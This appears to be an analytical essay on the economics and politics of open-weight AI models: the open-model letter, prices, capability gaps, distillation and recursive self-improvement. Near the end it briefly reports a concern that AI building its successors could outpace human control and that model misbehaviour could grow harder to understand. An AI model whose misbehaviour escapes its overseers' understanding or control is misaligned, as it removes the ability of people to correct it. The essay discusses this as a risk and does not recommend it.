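This is a convincing reason for OpenAI to release gpt-oss and for Google to release Gemma, but it doesn't explain why they signed the letter. The letter defends everyone's freedom to publish models, including ones as strong as Kimi K3. No official was threatening small American models in July, and the reported measures would have kept Chinese competitors away from American customers. If OpenAI had cared only about its sales that summer, it could have kept offering gpt-oss and stayed quiet.

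**Keeping developers on familiar tools.** Someone who builds a product on Gemma, Google's family of open models, learns how Google's models behave and writes prompts and tests to suit them. That may make Gemini, Google's closed family, the natural choice when the product needs a stronger model. Being chosen could bring Google a lot of business, since Demirer and colleagues found that most companies that use several models still send more than 90% of their traffic to one.

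In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out when a developer should be more open. In their economic model, a developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, and a second company adapts the AI model for its own users. Openness makes it easier for the second company to adapt the AI model, but also to switch when a rival one arrives later. Experience that is useful only with the first developer's models discourages the company from switching.

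If that experience is worth little, the developer cannot keep its customer for long, so it does best to open fully and charge a high fee while it can. If the experience is worth somewhat more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder. If it is worth a great deal, customers who build up experience now will stay and pay later, so the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though never completely. A company may therefore be very open either because it expects to keep its customers or because it expects to lose them.

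The theory fits a company like Alibaba, which publishes weights and charges for hosting, better than it fits OpenAI, which collects no fee when someone downloads gpt-oss. OpenAI also hasn't acted much like a company trying to keep developers with open models. Google is on its fourth version of Gemma, while gpt-oss dates from August 2025.

Jamison and Yu tried to measure the long-term benefit of openness. Using data from Hugging Face, they estimated that its immediate benefits cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attributed the rest to future benefits, because a developer can learn from what outsiders build and improve its next model. But they reached this estimate by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness and working out what future benefit would justify that choice. In their results, a company that published weights to please officials, or by mistake,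 would also seem to expect large future gains.

Some organisations cannot send their data to an outside service and need a model they can run on their own machines. They will not buy a closed model, so the developer loses no sales by giving them an open one. Taboga describes gpt-oss as built to run on minimal equipment, including consumer graphics chips, and Gemma as running on everything from phones to cloud servers.

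Google can later make money from customers who run models privately by selling them cloud services for less sensitive work. OpenAI has less to sell them, although it may prefer that they use gpt-oss rather than a Chinese model. There are also fewer of these customers than one might expect, because running a model privately takes specialised chips and skilled staff, and many regulated organisations want a supplier who will accept legal liability, which they don't get by downloading a model. Serving these customers is a sound reason to publish a small model, but it gives Google and OpenAI only a mild reason to defend Kimi K3.

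**Avoiding a precedent.** Companies that sell closed models may oppose a ban on open ones because they fear government control over their own releases. A government that bans one kind of model acquires staff and legal arguments that it can later use against another. In June, a Commerce Department order to suspend foreign users' access took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. She suggests that OpenAI may not want officials deciding which models a company can offer.

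This is a reason to sign the letter, unlike the first three. It applies to both OpenAI and Google, though there is less evidence about Google. When Brockman spoke to reporters the day before the letter came out, he avoided directly opposing a ban. He repeated that OpenAI believes in access and that "having more models is a good thing".

However, Anthropic had suffered more from government control than either company, and it did not sign. The letter also asks officials for restraint only towards open models. They could grant everything it asks for and still vet each closed release, so a company that feared vetting would be relying on them to extend the same restraint to closed models.

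OpenAI and Google may have signed the letter for goodwill. It committed them to nothing and put them on the same side as many of their customers. The final list of signatories on Microsoft's website includes software companies such as Notion and Replit, which build products on other companies' models. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

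Siegler notes that OpenAI and Google each pointed to open models they already offered. Staying off the list led some people to accuse Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Amodei had to publish a denial.

OpenAI stood to lose sales if Chinese models stayed available, but its signature could affect those sales only by changing what the government did. Suppose a ban would have brought OpenAI extra sales worth 100, and its signature made a ban one percentage point less likely. Signing would then have cost it 1 in expected sales. Officials might listen more closely to a company that argues against its own commercial interest, so perhaps the cost was 3 or 5, which is still small next to the sales at stake.

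Goodwill and the fear of a precedent together explain the signatures best, since they are the only reasons here that concern the letter itself. They are also consistent with the two companies not joining Nvidia's alliance or publishing their flagship models. If goodwill were the only reason, we would expect Anthropic to have signed too. But signing would have been harder for Anthropic to justify, because it had no open Claude model to point to and Amodei had argued publicly that released weights are hard to control.

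### The loss that counts

Publishing a model costs a company more than signing a letter, but often less than it seems, because free rivals may take much of the model's earnings anyway. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a year, and free rivals will take $8 million of that whatever the developer does. Publishing the weights then costs the developer only the remaining $2 million, so any benefit worth more than that justifies the release. If a flagship model earned the same amount but had no close free rival, competitors might take only $1 million, and publishing it would cost $9 million.

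*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that companies are less likely to release a language model openly the further it outperforms its rivals. Large technology companies are more likely to do so, as we would expect if they have other products to sell.

OpenAI's extra loss from releasing gpt-oss seems to have been small. Customers paying for the similar o4-mini could switch to it, but many could already have left for DeepSeek's R1, which had been free to download for more than six months. Rivals had also caught up on one of OpenAI's own safety tests, which measures practical knowledge in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

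It is hard to estimate how much business a developer would lose by publishing its flagship model. Customers do not move to a free rival just because it scores well, since they would have to rewrite their prompts, redo their tests and retrain their staff. They could switch to a free copy of the model they already use without doing any of this, so the developer would lose many customers whom rivals had failed to attract. This may be why OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed even though open ones are not far behind.

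### Whether free models have lowered prices

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it treats the 8 as fixed, when other developers' releases produced it. Each company may reason that its own release costs it only 2, but together their releases can make models nearly free. A release also makes it harder for the developer to charge full price for its better products, because every customer can use the free model to bargain for a discount.

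If customers think a closed model is worth 15 more per unit than a free one that costs the same to run, its seller cannot charge much more than 15. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open alternative can hold down a closed seller's price even if no customers switch to it. Axios saw the same danger for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose profit margins could shrink just as they prepare to go public. On this view, OpenAI has a strong interest in there being fewer open models.

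Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the performance of 2023's best models had fallen roughly a thousandfold by late 2025. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence. But the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same, because they kept moving to better models.

Closed sellers also kept most of the business. Nagle and Yue (2025) calculated that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at around six times the price of open ones. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, but its customers can switch models more easily than most, so if closed sellers can charge that much more there, they can probably do so elsewhere. Some of the price gap may reflect reliability and support, which performance tests do not measure.

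Prices have fallen much faster for ordinary models than for the best ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026 and estimates how long prices took to halve.

| Type of model | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| Cheap | 1.1 years |
| Mid-priced | 1.5 years |
| Flagship | 3.6 years, with hardly any consistent trend |

This looks like what we would expect if free models compete mainly with ordinary ones. But Du sorted the models partly by price, counting those above about $5 per million input tokens as flagships. A flagship that became much cheaper would drop out of the group, so flagship prices appear to fall slowly partly because of how the models were sorted.

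Du also writes that each major open release triggers price cuts by closed competitors, but does not test this directly. The statistics show that prices started falling faster around May 2024. At that time, DeepSeek offered a very cheap open model, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens. The 62 prices are not enough to show whether OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek or its own costs had fallen.

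R1's release is more informative because its price was so far below OpenAI's. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, which was about as good at mathematical and scientific reasoning. Eleven days later OpenAI responded with a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10. In late February it introduced GPT-4.5 at $75, its highest price yet and about 30 times that of its standard model.

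Moonshot charged nearly as much for Kimi K3 as the leading companies charged for their models, so its release did not make prices collapse either. Taboga compares list prices with the cost of running one standard set of tests, which accounts for how many tokens each model uses to reach an answer. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3.

| Model | Input price, per million tokens | Output price, per million tokens | Cost of the full test set |
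|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used so many that the whole job was only 29% cheaper. It was also less than half as fast. Once Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could host K3, which should push its price down, though they would still have to run a very large model.

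Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July. Their traffic still nearly tripled, but OpenRouter's total traffic grew even faster. Companies also earn much less from a token of translation than from a token of difficult programming. MBI Deep Dives quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thinks cheap, mostly open models probably handle most of the volume while the most intelligent models still earn most of the money. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, likewise describes two economies growing at different speeds, with the closed companies selling to the top end of office work.

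Free models have therefore probably made routine AI work cheaper, but they have so far had little effect on the price of the best model. So OpenAI's support for open weights is less self-defeating than the objection suggests, as long as its flagship model stays clearly ahead. Investors seem to have drawn a similar distinction when K3 came out. Over three days that also brought a lot of unrelated news, contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%, respectively. Shares in Zhipu, which had just lost the lead among open models and had few other products to sell, fell by 35%.

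## How falling behind changes a company's position

Meta made its money from advertising throughout 2026 but changed its policy on open weights twice, so its source of income can't explain the changes. A common explanation is that a developer behind the leader gains more from opening its models, because it has less revenue to lose and more users to win, and that it closes them as it catches up.

Suppose a market has 100 customers, and a developer that publishes the weights of its best model loses 4 for each customer it already has and gains 1, through reputation or later sales, for each customer it doesn't have. A developer with 5 customers would lose 20 and gain 95, so it would publish, while one with 40 customers would lose 160 and gain 60, so it would keep the weights. The loss and the gain are equal at 20 customers.

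The calculation counts customers, but people who call a company "behind" usually mean that its models score lower on tests. A company with few customers can still score close to the leader. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many tests into one number. Eight points on the index is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

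### Meta's two changes of policy

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. SemiAnalysis calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, but it scored 113 on Epoch's index, well below GPT-4's 126. Meta had hardly any income from models to lose. It released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Meta became slower to publish its models' weights before it stopped publishing them. According to a study by the analyst firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's weights 96 days after the announcement. It never published the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

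In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. According to *Life After Llama*, this was Meta's first new model since it reorganised its AI laboratories, after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, against 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, so Meta had nearly caught up but was not in the lead when it released a closed model.

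Meta partly reversed this policy on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on a laptop, under a permissive licence. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that the company also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. In an essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presented Meta's open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026).

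Meta had promised to release an open-weight version of Spark in "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released the model on 15 October, more than nine weeks later, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By then Spark was no longer Meta's best model, because the company had announced Wonder and Wonder Full that Monday.

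Four months is a short time to fall behind, so Meta's August reversal probably had another cause. Free models had improved a great deal since April. Spark had started about 3 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released twelve days later. By August anyone could download Kimi K3, and Alibaba was about to publish a model of similar size. A closed Spark would have had to compete with much stronger free models, so Meta had less to lose by publishing it. The gap between Spark and the best free model may therefore have mattered more to Meta than the gap with OpenAI.

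Patience, by contrast, thinks Meta's open models are mainly a way to get its AI onto hardware it does not control. This explanation fits Glimmer well, since laptops can run it, but fits the 816-billion-weight Spark poorly.

### OpenAI, Alibaba and Amazon

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 before it had a paid service, then kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. On 5 August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time* notes that they followed DeepSeek's release that January.

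Two days after releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scored 141, and a Qwen model that Alibaba had released for free in July scored 146. OpenAI was behind only among people who download models, where it had nothing recent to offer and no customers to lose, so a lag in its best model does not explain why it released open weights. DeepSeek's success is a plausible trigger, but the main evidence for it is the order of events.

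Alibaba has long divided its models into an open line and a larger closed line called Max. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this split back to 2024. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025. Epoch estimates that model's score at about 145, five points below GPT-5 and roughly level with Alibaba's open Qwen model at the time, but the estimate is very uncertain. The simple hypothesis predicts that Alibaba would have released Qwen3-Max's weights.

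The following summer, Alibaba made an exception and released a Max model's weights for the first time. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after Kimi K3 came out, ranking it second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, and published the weights on 13 August. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba may have wanted to disrupt K3's momentum, since Moonshot was using the delay before releasing K3's weights to turn interest into paying customers. Alibaba limited commercial use of the full-size model but released a 27-billion-weight version under a permissive licence.

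In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, kept it closed and promised smaller open versions. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. This fits the hypothesis well, because Alibaba released the weights of its previous flagship when it ranked itself second, then withheld those of the new one when it claimed to rival the leaders. But Alibaba was also returning to its usual policy of keeping flagships closed. It had also strengthened the new model's security after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models and hacking, so it could have kept the model closed out of caution.

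Amazon is the latest follower to publish a model's weights, with Ergo. A year earlier, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often lack a clear economic model, according to @IT's summary. Amazon built Ergo mainly for software engineering and AI agents. The model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them per token. It scored 65.4 on an internal Amazon test, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

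A company that has fallen behind has little model revenue to protect. But Amazon was also behind when it kept its Nova models closed, so being behind was not enough on its own to make it publish weights. Ergo's successors should be a good test of the hypothesis. Amazon plans to train larger models, and under the hypothesis it will close them if it catches up. However, its interest in selling computing gives it a reason to keep publishing.

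### Followers that stayed closed

The table compares six decisions by the models' scores on Epoch's index. The last column gives a leading closed model of the time.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Open | 113 | GPT-4: 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 141 | GPT-5: 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Closed | 145 | GPT-5: 150 |
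| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 145 | GPT-5: 150 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | 155 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 152 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 158 |

Alibaba and Anthropic trailed by 5 points and kept their model weights closed, while Moonshot trailed by 6 and published its weights. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so nobody could have used them to predict the companies' decisions.

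Anthropic is the clearest case against the hypothesis. It has never published the weights of any Claude model, even though in August 2025 its flagship, Claude Opus 4.1, had an average score no higher than that of Alibaba's free Qwen model. Anthropic had plenty of paying customers by then, and the risk of losing them might explain why it kept its weights closed. But it also kept them closed in its early years, when it had few customers.

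Moonshot, which also looks like a counterexample, published K3 when the model was close to the frontier but the company's business was much further behind. According to Interconnects, K3 came third on the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June, while @IT's summary puts the valuations that Anthropic and OpenAI have to justify at nearly $1 trillion. On the customer version of the hypothesis, Moonshot still stood to gain more from attracting users than it risked losing in revenue.

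Moonshot is also becoming a little less open. It attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2, and it sold access to K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights. The Decoder reports that the company planned to go public in as little as six months, and investors may care more about paying customers than about downloads.

In these cases, no company with the leading model published its weights. Some trailing companies published theirs and others didn't. A trailing company therefore seems to have less to lose by publishing, but it also needs something to gain, such as cloud customers or attention, and no strong objection to losing control of the weights.

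### How far behind the open models are

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka measured it on 3 December 2026 by finding when closed models had reached each open model's Artificial Analysis score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, level with the best closed models of about the start of September. Ergo was 177 days behind, level with those of early June.

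Epoch AI's latest estimate is that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

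This rule is generous because an open model can pass while losing 95% of the comparisons. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Their earlier study had found an average gap of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so on Epoch's measure the gap had widened slightly before K3 appeared. Interconnects thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to about 3–5.

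The real gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

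The gap also differs by task, including cyber tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8. On professional knowledge work it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which by the standard formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

A model can also be free to download but too large for some users to run themselves. Mozilla's suggested setup for K3 uses 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone who wants to run a model privately therefore faces a wider gap with the top models than someone who rents K3 from a hosting company.

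### The fear that the world will build on Chinese models

The argument about followers also applies to countries. The strongest American models are closed, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, worries that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative.

@IT's summary describes open weights as part of China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, with a state fund of about $8 billion helping to support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. In *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, the Chinese blogger FuneralAI adds a political reason. FuneralAI accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic have a large lead, but argues that open weights unite everyone else against the closed laboratories. Hundreds of American companies defended access to K3 in July, and FuneralAI doubts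 they would have done so for a closed Chinese model. For a company facing American sanctions, such support could be worth more than sales, but my calculation with 100 customers leaves it out.

Usage figures seem to bear out the American fear. RedMonk cites figures showing that Chinese models' share of companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in May OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and Chinese laboratories about equally. In June, use of the American models grew by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese models tripled. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used by tokens in August, seven of them built by Chinese developers.

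These figures leave out most of the market, including ChatGPT use, companies' direct purchases from Anthropic, and models people run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap new one.

Token counts also measure the volume of text, not requests or money. An agent that rereads a large program all night can use more tokens than thousands of short questions. In June the five models with the most tokens on OpenRouter all had open weights, but open models still did not lead in requests, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains. That changed on 3 August, when DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks.

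The difference in revenue is larger. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That share follows from Nagle and Yue's figures, in which closed models had 80% of the tokens at six times the price. The closed share of tokens has fallen a great deal since then. The four big closed developers had 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of July 2026, but if they still earned six times as much per token, they would have taken about 64% of the revenue.

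American clouds also sell access to Chinese developers' models, so the developers do not collect all the revenue from them. The Hindustan Times reports, for example, that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million tokens from DeepSeek and $0.18 from the cheapest other host.

Surveys show more even use of open and closed models than OpenRouter's data does. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were used in finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Among large enterprises, 73% had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate its use. None of these surveys shows what share of a company's work is done with each kind of model.

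It is also unclear how much a country loses when others build on Chinese weights. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that runs in Brazil, so users depend on the developer less than they would on the provider of a closed service or the supplier of a telephone network. They still rely on the developer for the next version, and could inherit hidden flaws or political bias from the model's training.

### Distillation

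Distillation can help a follower catch up because copying a skill is cheaper than discovering it. The leader pays experts to write examples, builds practice tasks and runs long training experiments, many of which fail. A follower can skip most of that by collecting the finished model's answers to hard problems, discarding those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and training on the rest. The follower still needs a capable starting model, and that model tends to learn only the skills shown in the answers to the follower's questions.

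The numbers in Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba show how cheap this can be. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced a 2,000-token answer, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max. Even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost less than $3 million. They can't replace a model's basic training, but they could be very useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches the model to write code or use tools.

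OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, Ars Technica reports. Their complaints rest on their terms of service. According to @IT's summary, lawyers disagree about how copyright applies to model weights, so developers accuse one another of breaking a contract rather than infringing copyright. A contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that used false names, which helps explain why American companies turned to the government.

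Alibaba has rejected Anthropic's accusation. FuneralAI says that reaching Claude through resellers, or "transfer stations", is a familiar way to raise benchmark scores, but that something always gets lost in the copying. This is one blogger's description of an industry and does not show what any particular company did.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but Moonshot had little time to do so before launching K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, export controls then kept it offline for nearly three weeks, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected useful answers in the remaining time, but it could not have built most of a model that way. It may have used earlier Claude models for longer. Interconnects attributes K3 mainly to good work on data, algorithms, architecture and training tasks, which is compatible with some distillation.

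Publishing weights makes distillation easier to do and harder to detect, because a rival can run its own copy with no limits and no logs for the developer to check. The rival can also skip distillation and train the published model further. A company that worries about being copied therefore has a strong reason to keep its best model closed.

### Two fears with opposite remedies

American companies and officials talk about "falling behind China" in two senses. They may fear that the rest of the world will adopt Chinese models, or that Chinese developers will build better ones than America has.

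If adoption is the problem, American developers should release more open models. People who want to download a model will choose a Chinese one when there is no good American alternative. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August and urged Washington to support American open models.

If a company is worried about its rivals' capabilities, it should release less. Publishing a frontier model's weights would let any rival with enough chips catch up. Amodei's proposals to restrict chips and covert distillation follow from this worry, as does keeping the strongest weights private.

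Measures against one danger can worsen the other. The Hindustan Times article says the American government's unpredictable approach to granting access to Fable and Sol is pushing customers towards Chinese open models. Banning the use of Chinese models in America would protect some domestic sales but would not win customers in India or Brazil.

The conflict is smaller for models that are no better than those already available for free. Amazon's Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's count, so releasing it gave Chinese laboratories little general ability that they lacked, though they may learn something from how Amazon built it. America could publish many models at that level without giving up much of its lead. But customers who want the strongest free model would still choose K3.1 Pro, so Amazon has to attract customers in other ways, such as by advertising that Ergo generates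 more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's own chips.

The harder choice is whether to publish a model better than the best Chinese open model. Doing so would probably win more users, but it would give up some or all of a lead that is now roughly three months on public tests. Even a lead that short may be worth protecting, because some developers expect AI to speed up AI research, which could make the lead grow.

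## How AI that improves AI bears on releasing weights

A three-month lead matters much more if it is about to become a one-year lead. The main reason to expect a lead to grow this way is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so that progress speeds up further progress.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a wide sense and a narrow one. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. They said that AI had not reached that point and might never do so. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing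 ability to build the next generation of AI, and he called this recursive self-improvement. The two statements sound contradictory, but they are about different things. Amodei has since started calling the narrow version "full RSI".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark put the chance of the narrow version, in which an AI model fully trains its successor, at more than 60% by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The evidence Anthropic published a month later is mostly about the wide version.

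By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new and mostly unreleased model, as they would have without AI. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

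Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster version must pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly and the investigation had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. This selection favored Claude, however. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the second copy preferred the models' suggestions only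 about 20% of the time.

OpenAI also expects AI to take over much of AI research. Amodei cites OpenAI's *An alien mind* as evidence that self-improvement is starting across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter in which employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer on the day the letter came out that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Endorsing a letter is a weaker commitment than making a dated forecast, but it would be odd for OpenAI to endorse that statement if it thought it was false.

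METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI tools were helping, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Some of that acceleration may come from extra chips and staff.

### How a lead could widen

The argument that connects self-improvement with open weights has four steps:

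1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The company that runs the strongest model internally gets the largest speed-up, and gets it first.
3. If that company is already ahead, it moves faster than its rivals and its lead grows.
4. Publishing the weights of a strong model gives other developers part of the same speed-up.

Anthropic's writing supports the first two steps fairly directly. The fourth is an inference, because Favaro and Clark do not mention open weights in their paper on self-improvement, and Amodei did not mention self-improvement in his July statement setting out Anthropic's position on open weights.

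An example with invented numbers shows how much the fourth step could matter. The unit of progress is a month of research at normal speed, meaning without help from AI. In the example, a leader starts 4 months ahead and works at twice the normal speed, so it makes 24 months of progress in a year. A follower working at normal speed makes 12, and the lead grows to 4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months. If an open model lets the follower work at 1.6 times the normal speed, the follower makes 19.2 months of progress and the lead grows to only 8.8 months.

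| After one year | Follower without an open model | Follower with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's progress | 12 months | 19.2 months |
| Leader's lead, in months of normal research | 16 | 8.8 |
| Time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level | 16 months | 5.5 months |
| Gap that a tester would measure | 8 months | 4.4 months |

The open model prevents more than half of the widening but not all of it, because the follower is still slower than the leader.

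The last row shows why published estimates of the capability gap might miss a widening lead. Raschka and Epoch AI measure the gap in calendar time. A leader that works at double speed covers 16 months of normal research in 8 calendar months, so they would measure a 16-month research lead as an 8-month gap. With the open model, the measured gap grows only from 4 months to 4.4 over the year, while the lead in research more than doubles. The fairly steady gaps of recent years therefore don't show that leads have stopped growing, though we would also see steady gaps if AI had not sped anything up.

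Given METR's estimate, 2 is a reasonable figure for the leader, although Anthropic was already getting some help from AI a year ago. The figure of 1.6 is a guess.

The example also treats the open model only as a research assistant, but a follower can train published weights further. If the leader published its best model, the follower would start the next round from the leader's level without paying to develop the models in between. Self-improvement therefore strengthens the case for keeping the best weights private and guarding them against theft, since a thief would gain as much as someone who downloaded them.

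### What followers should want

Nothing in the four steps tells a company whether open weights are good or bad. That depends on what it wants to happen.

A follower that wants to keep up should want other companies to publish strong open models. In the example, having one is worth 7.2 months of research a year. A follower that publishes its own model gets no research speed-up from doing so, though it also gives little away to the leader, which already has a better model. Other followers gain the most. Each follower would therefore like the others to publish, which may be part of the reason so many trailing companies signed the July letter.

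That is a guess about motives, because the signatories did not make the argument. They do use the phrase "self-improving models", but in the version on Microsoft's website it appears in a passage about customers who want to own the value they create with AI. An insurer, for example, might keep training its own copy of an open model on claims its staff have corrected. The model would get better at handling claims, but it would not help anybody build a more capable successor. Readers who know the phrase from the debate about AI research could easily misread it here.

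### Amodei's case for slowing down

A developer that fears losing control of AI reaches a different conclusion if it also believes that developers can use extra time to make models safer. Amodei holds both views. He worries that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. Favaro and Clark describe one way this could happen. The rare misbehaviour of today's models could grow more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next.

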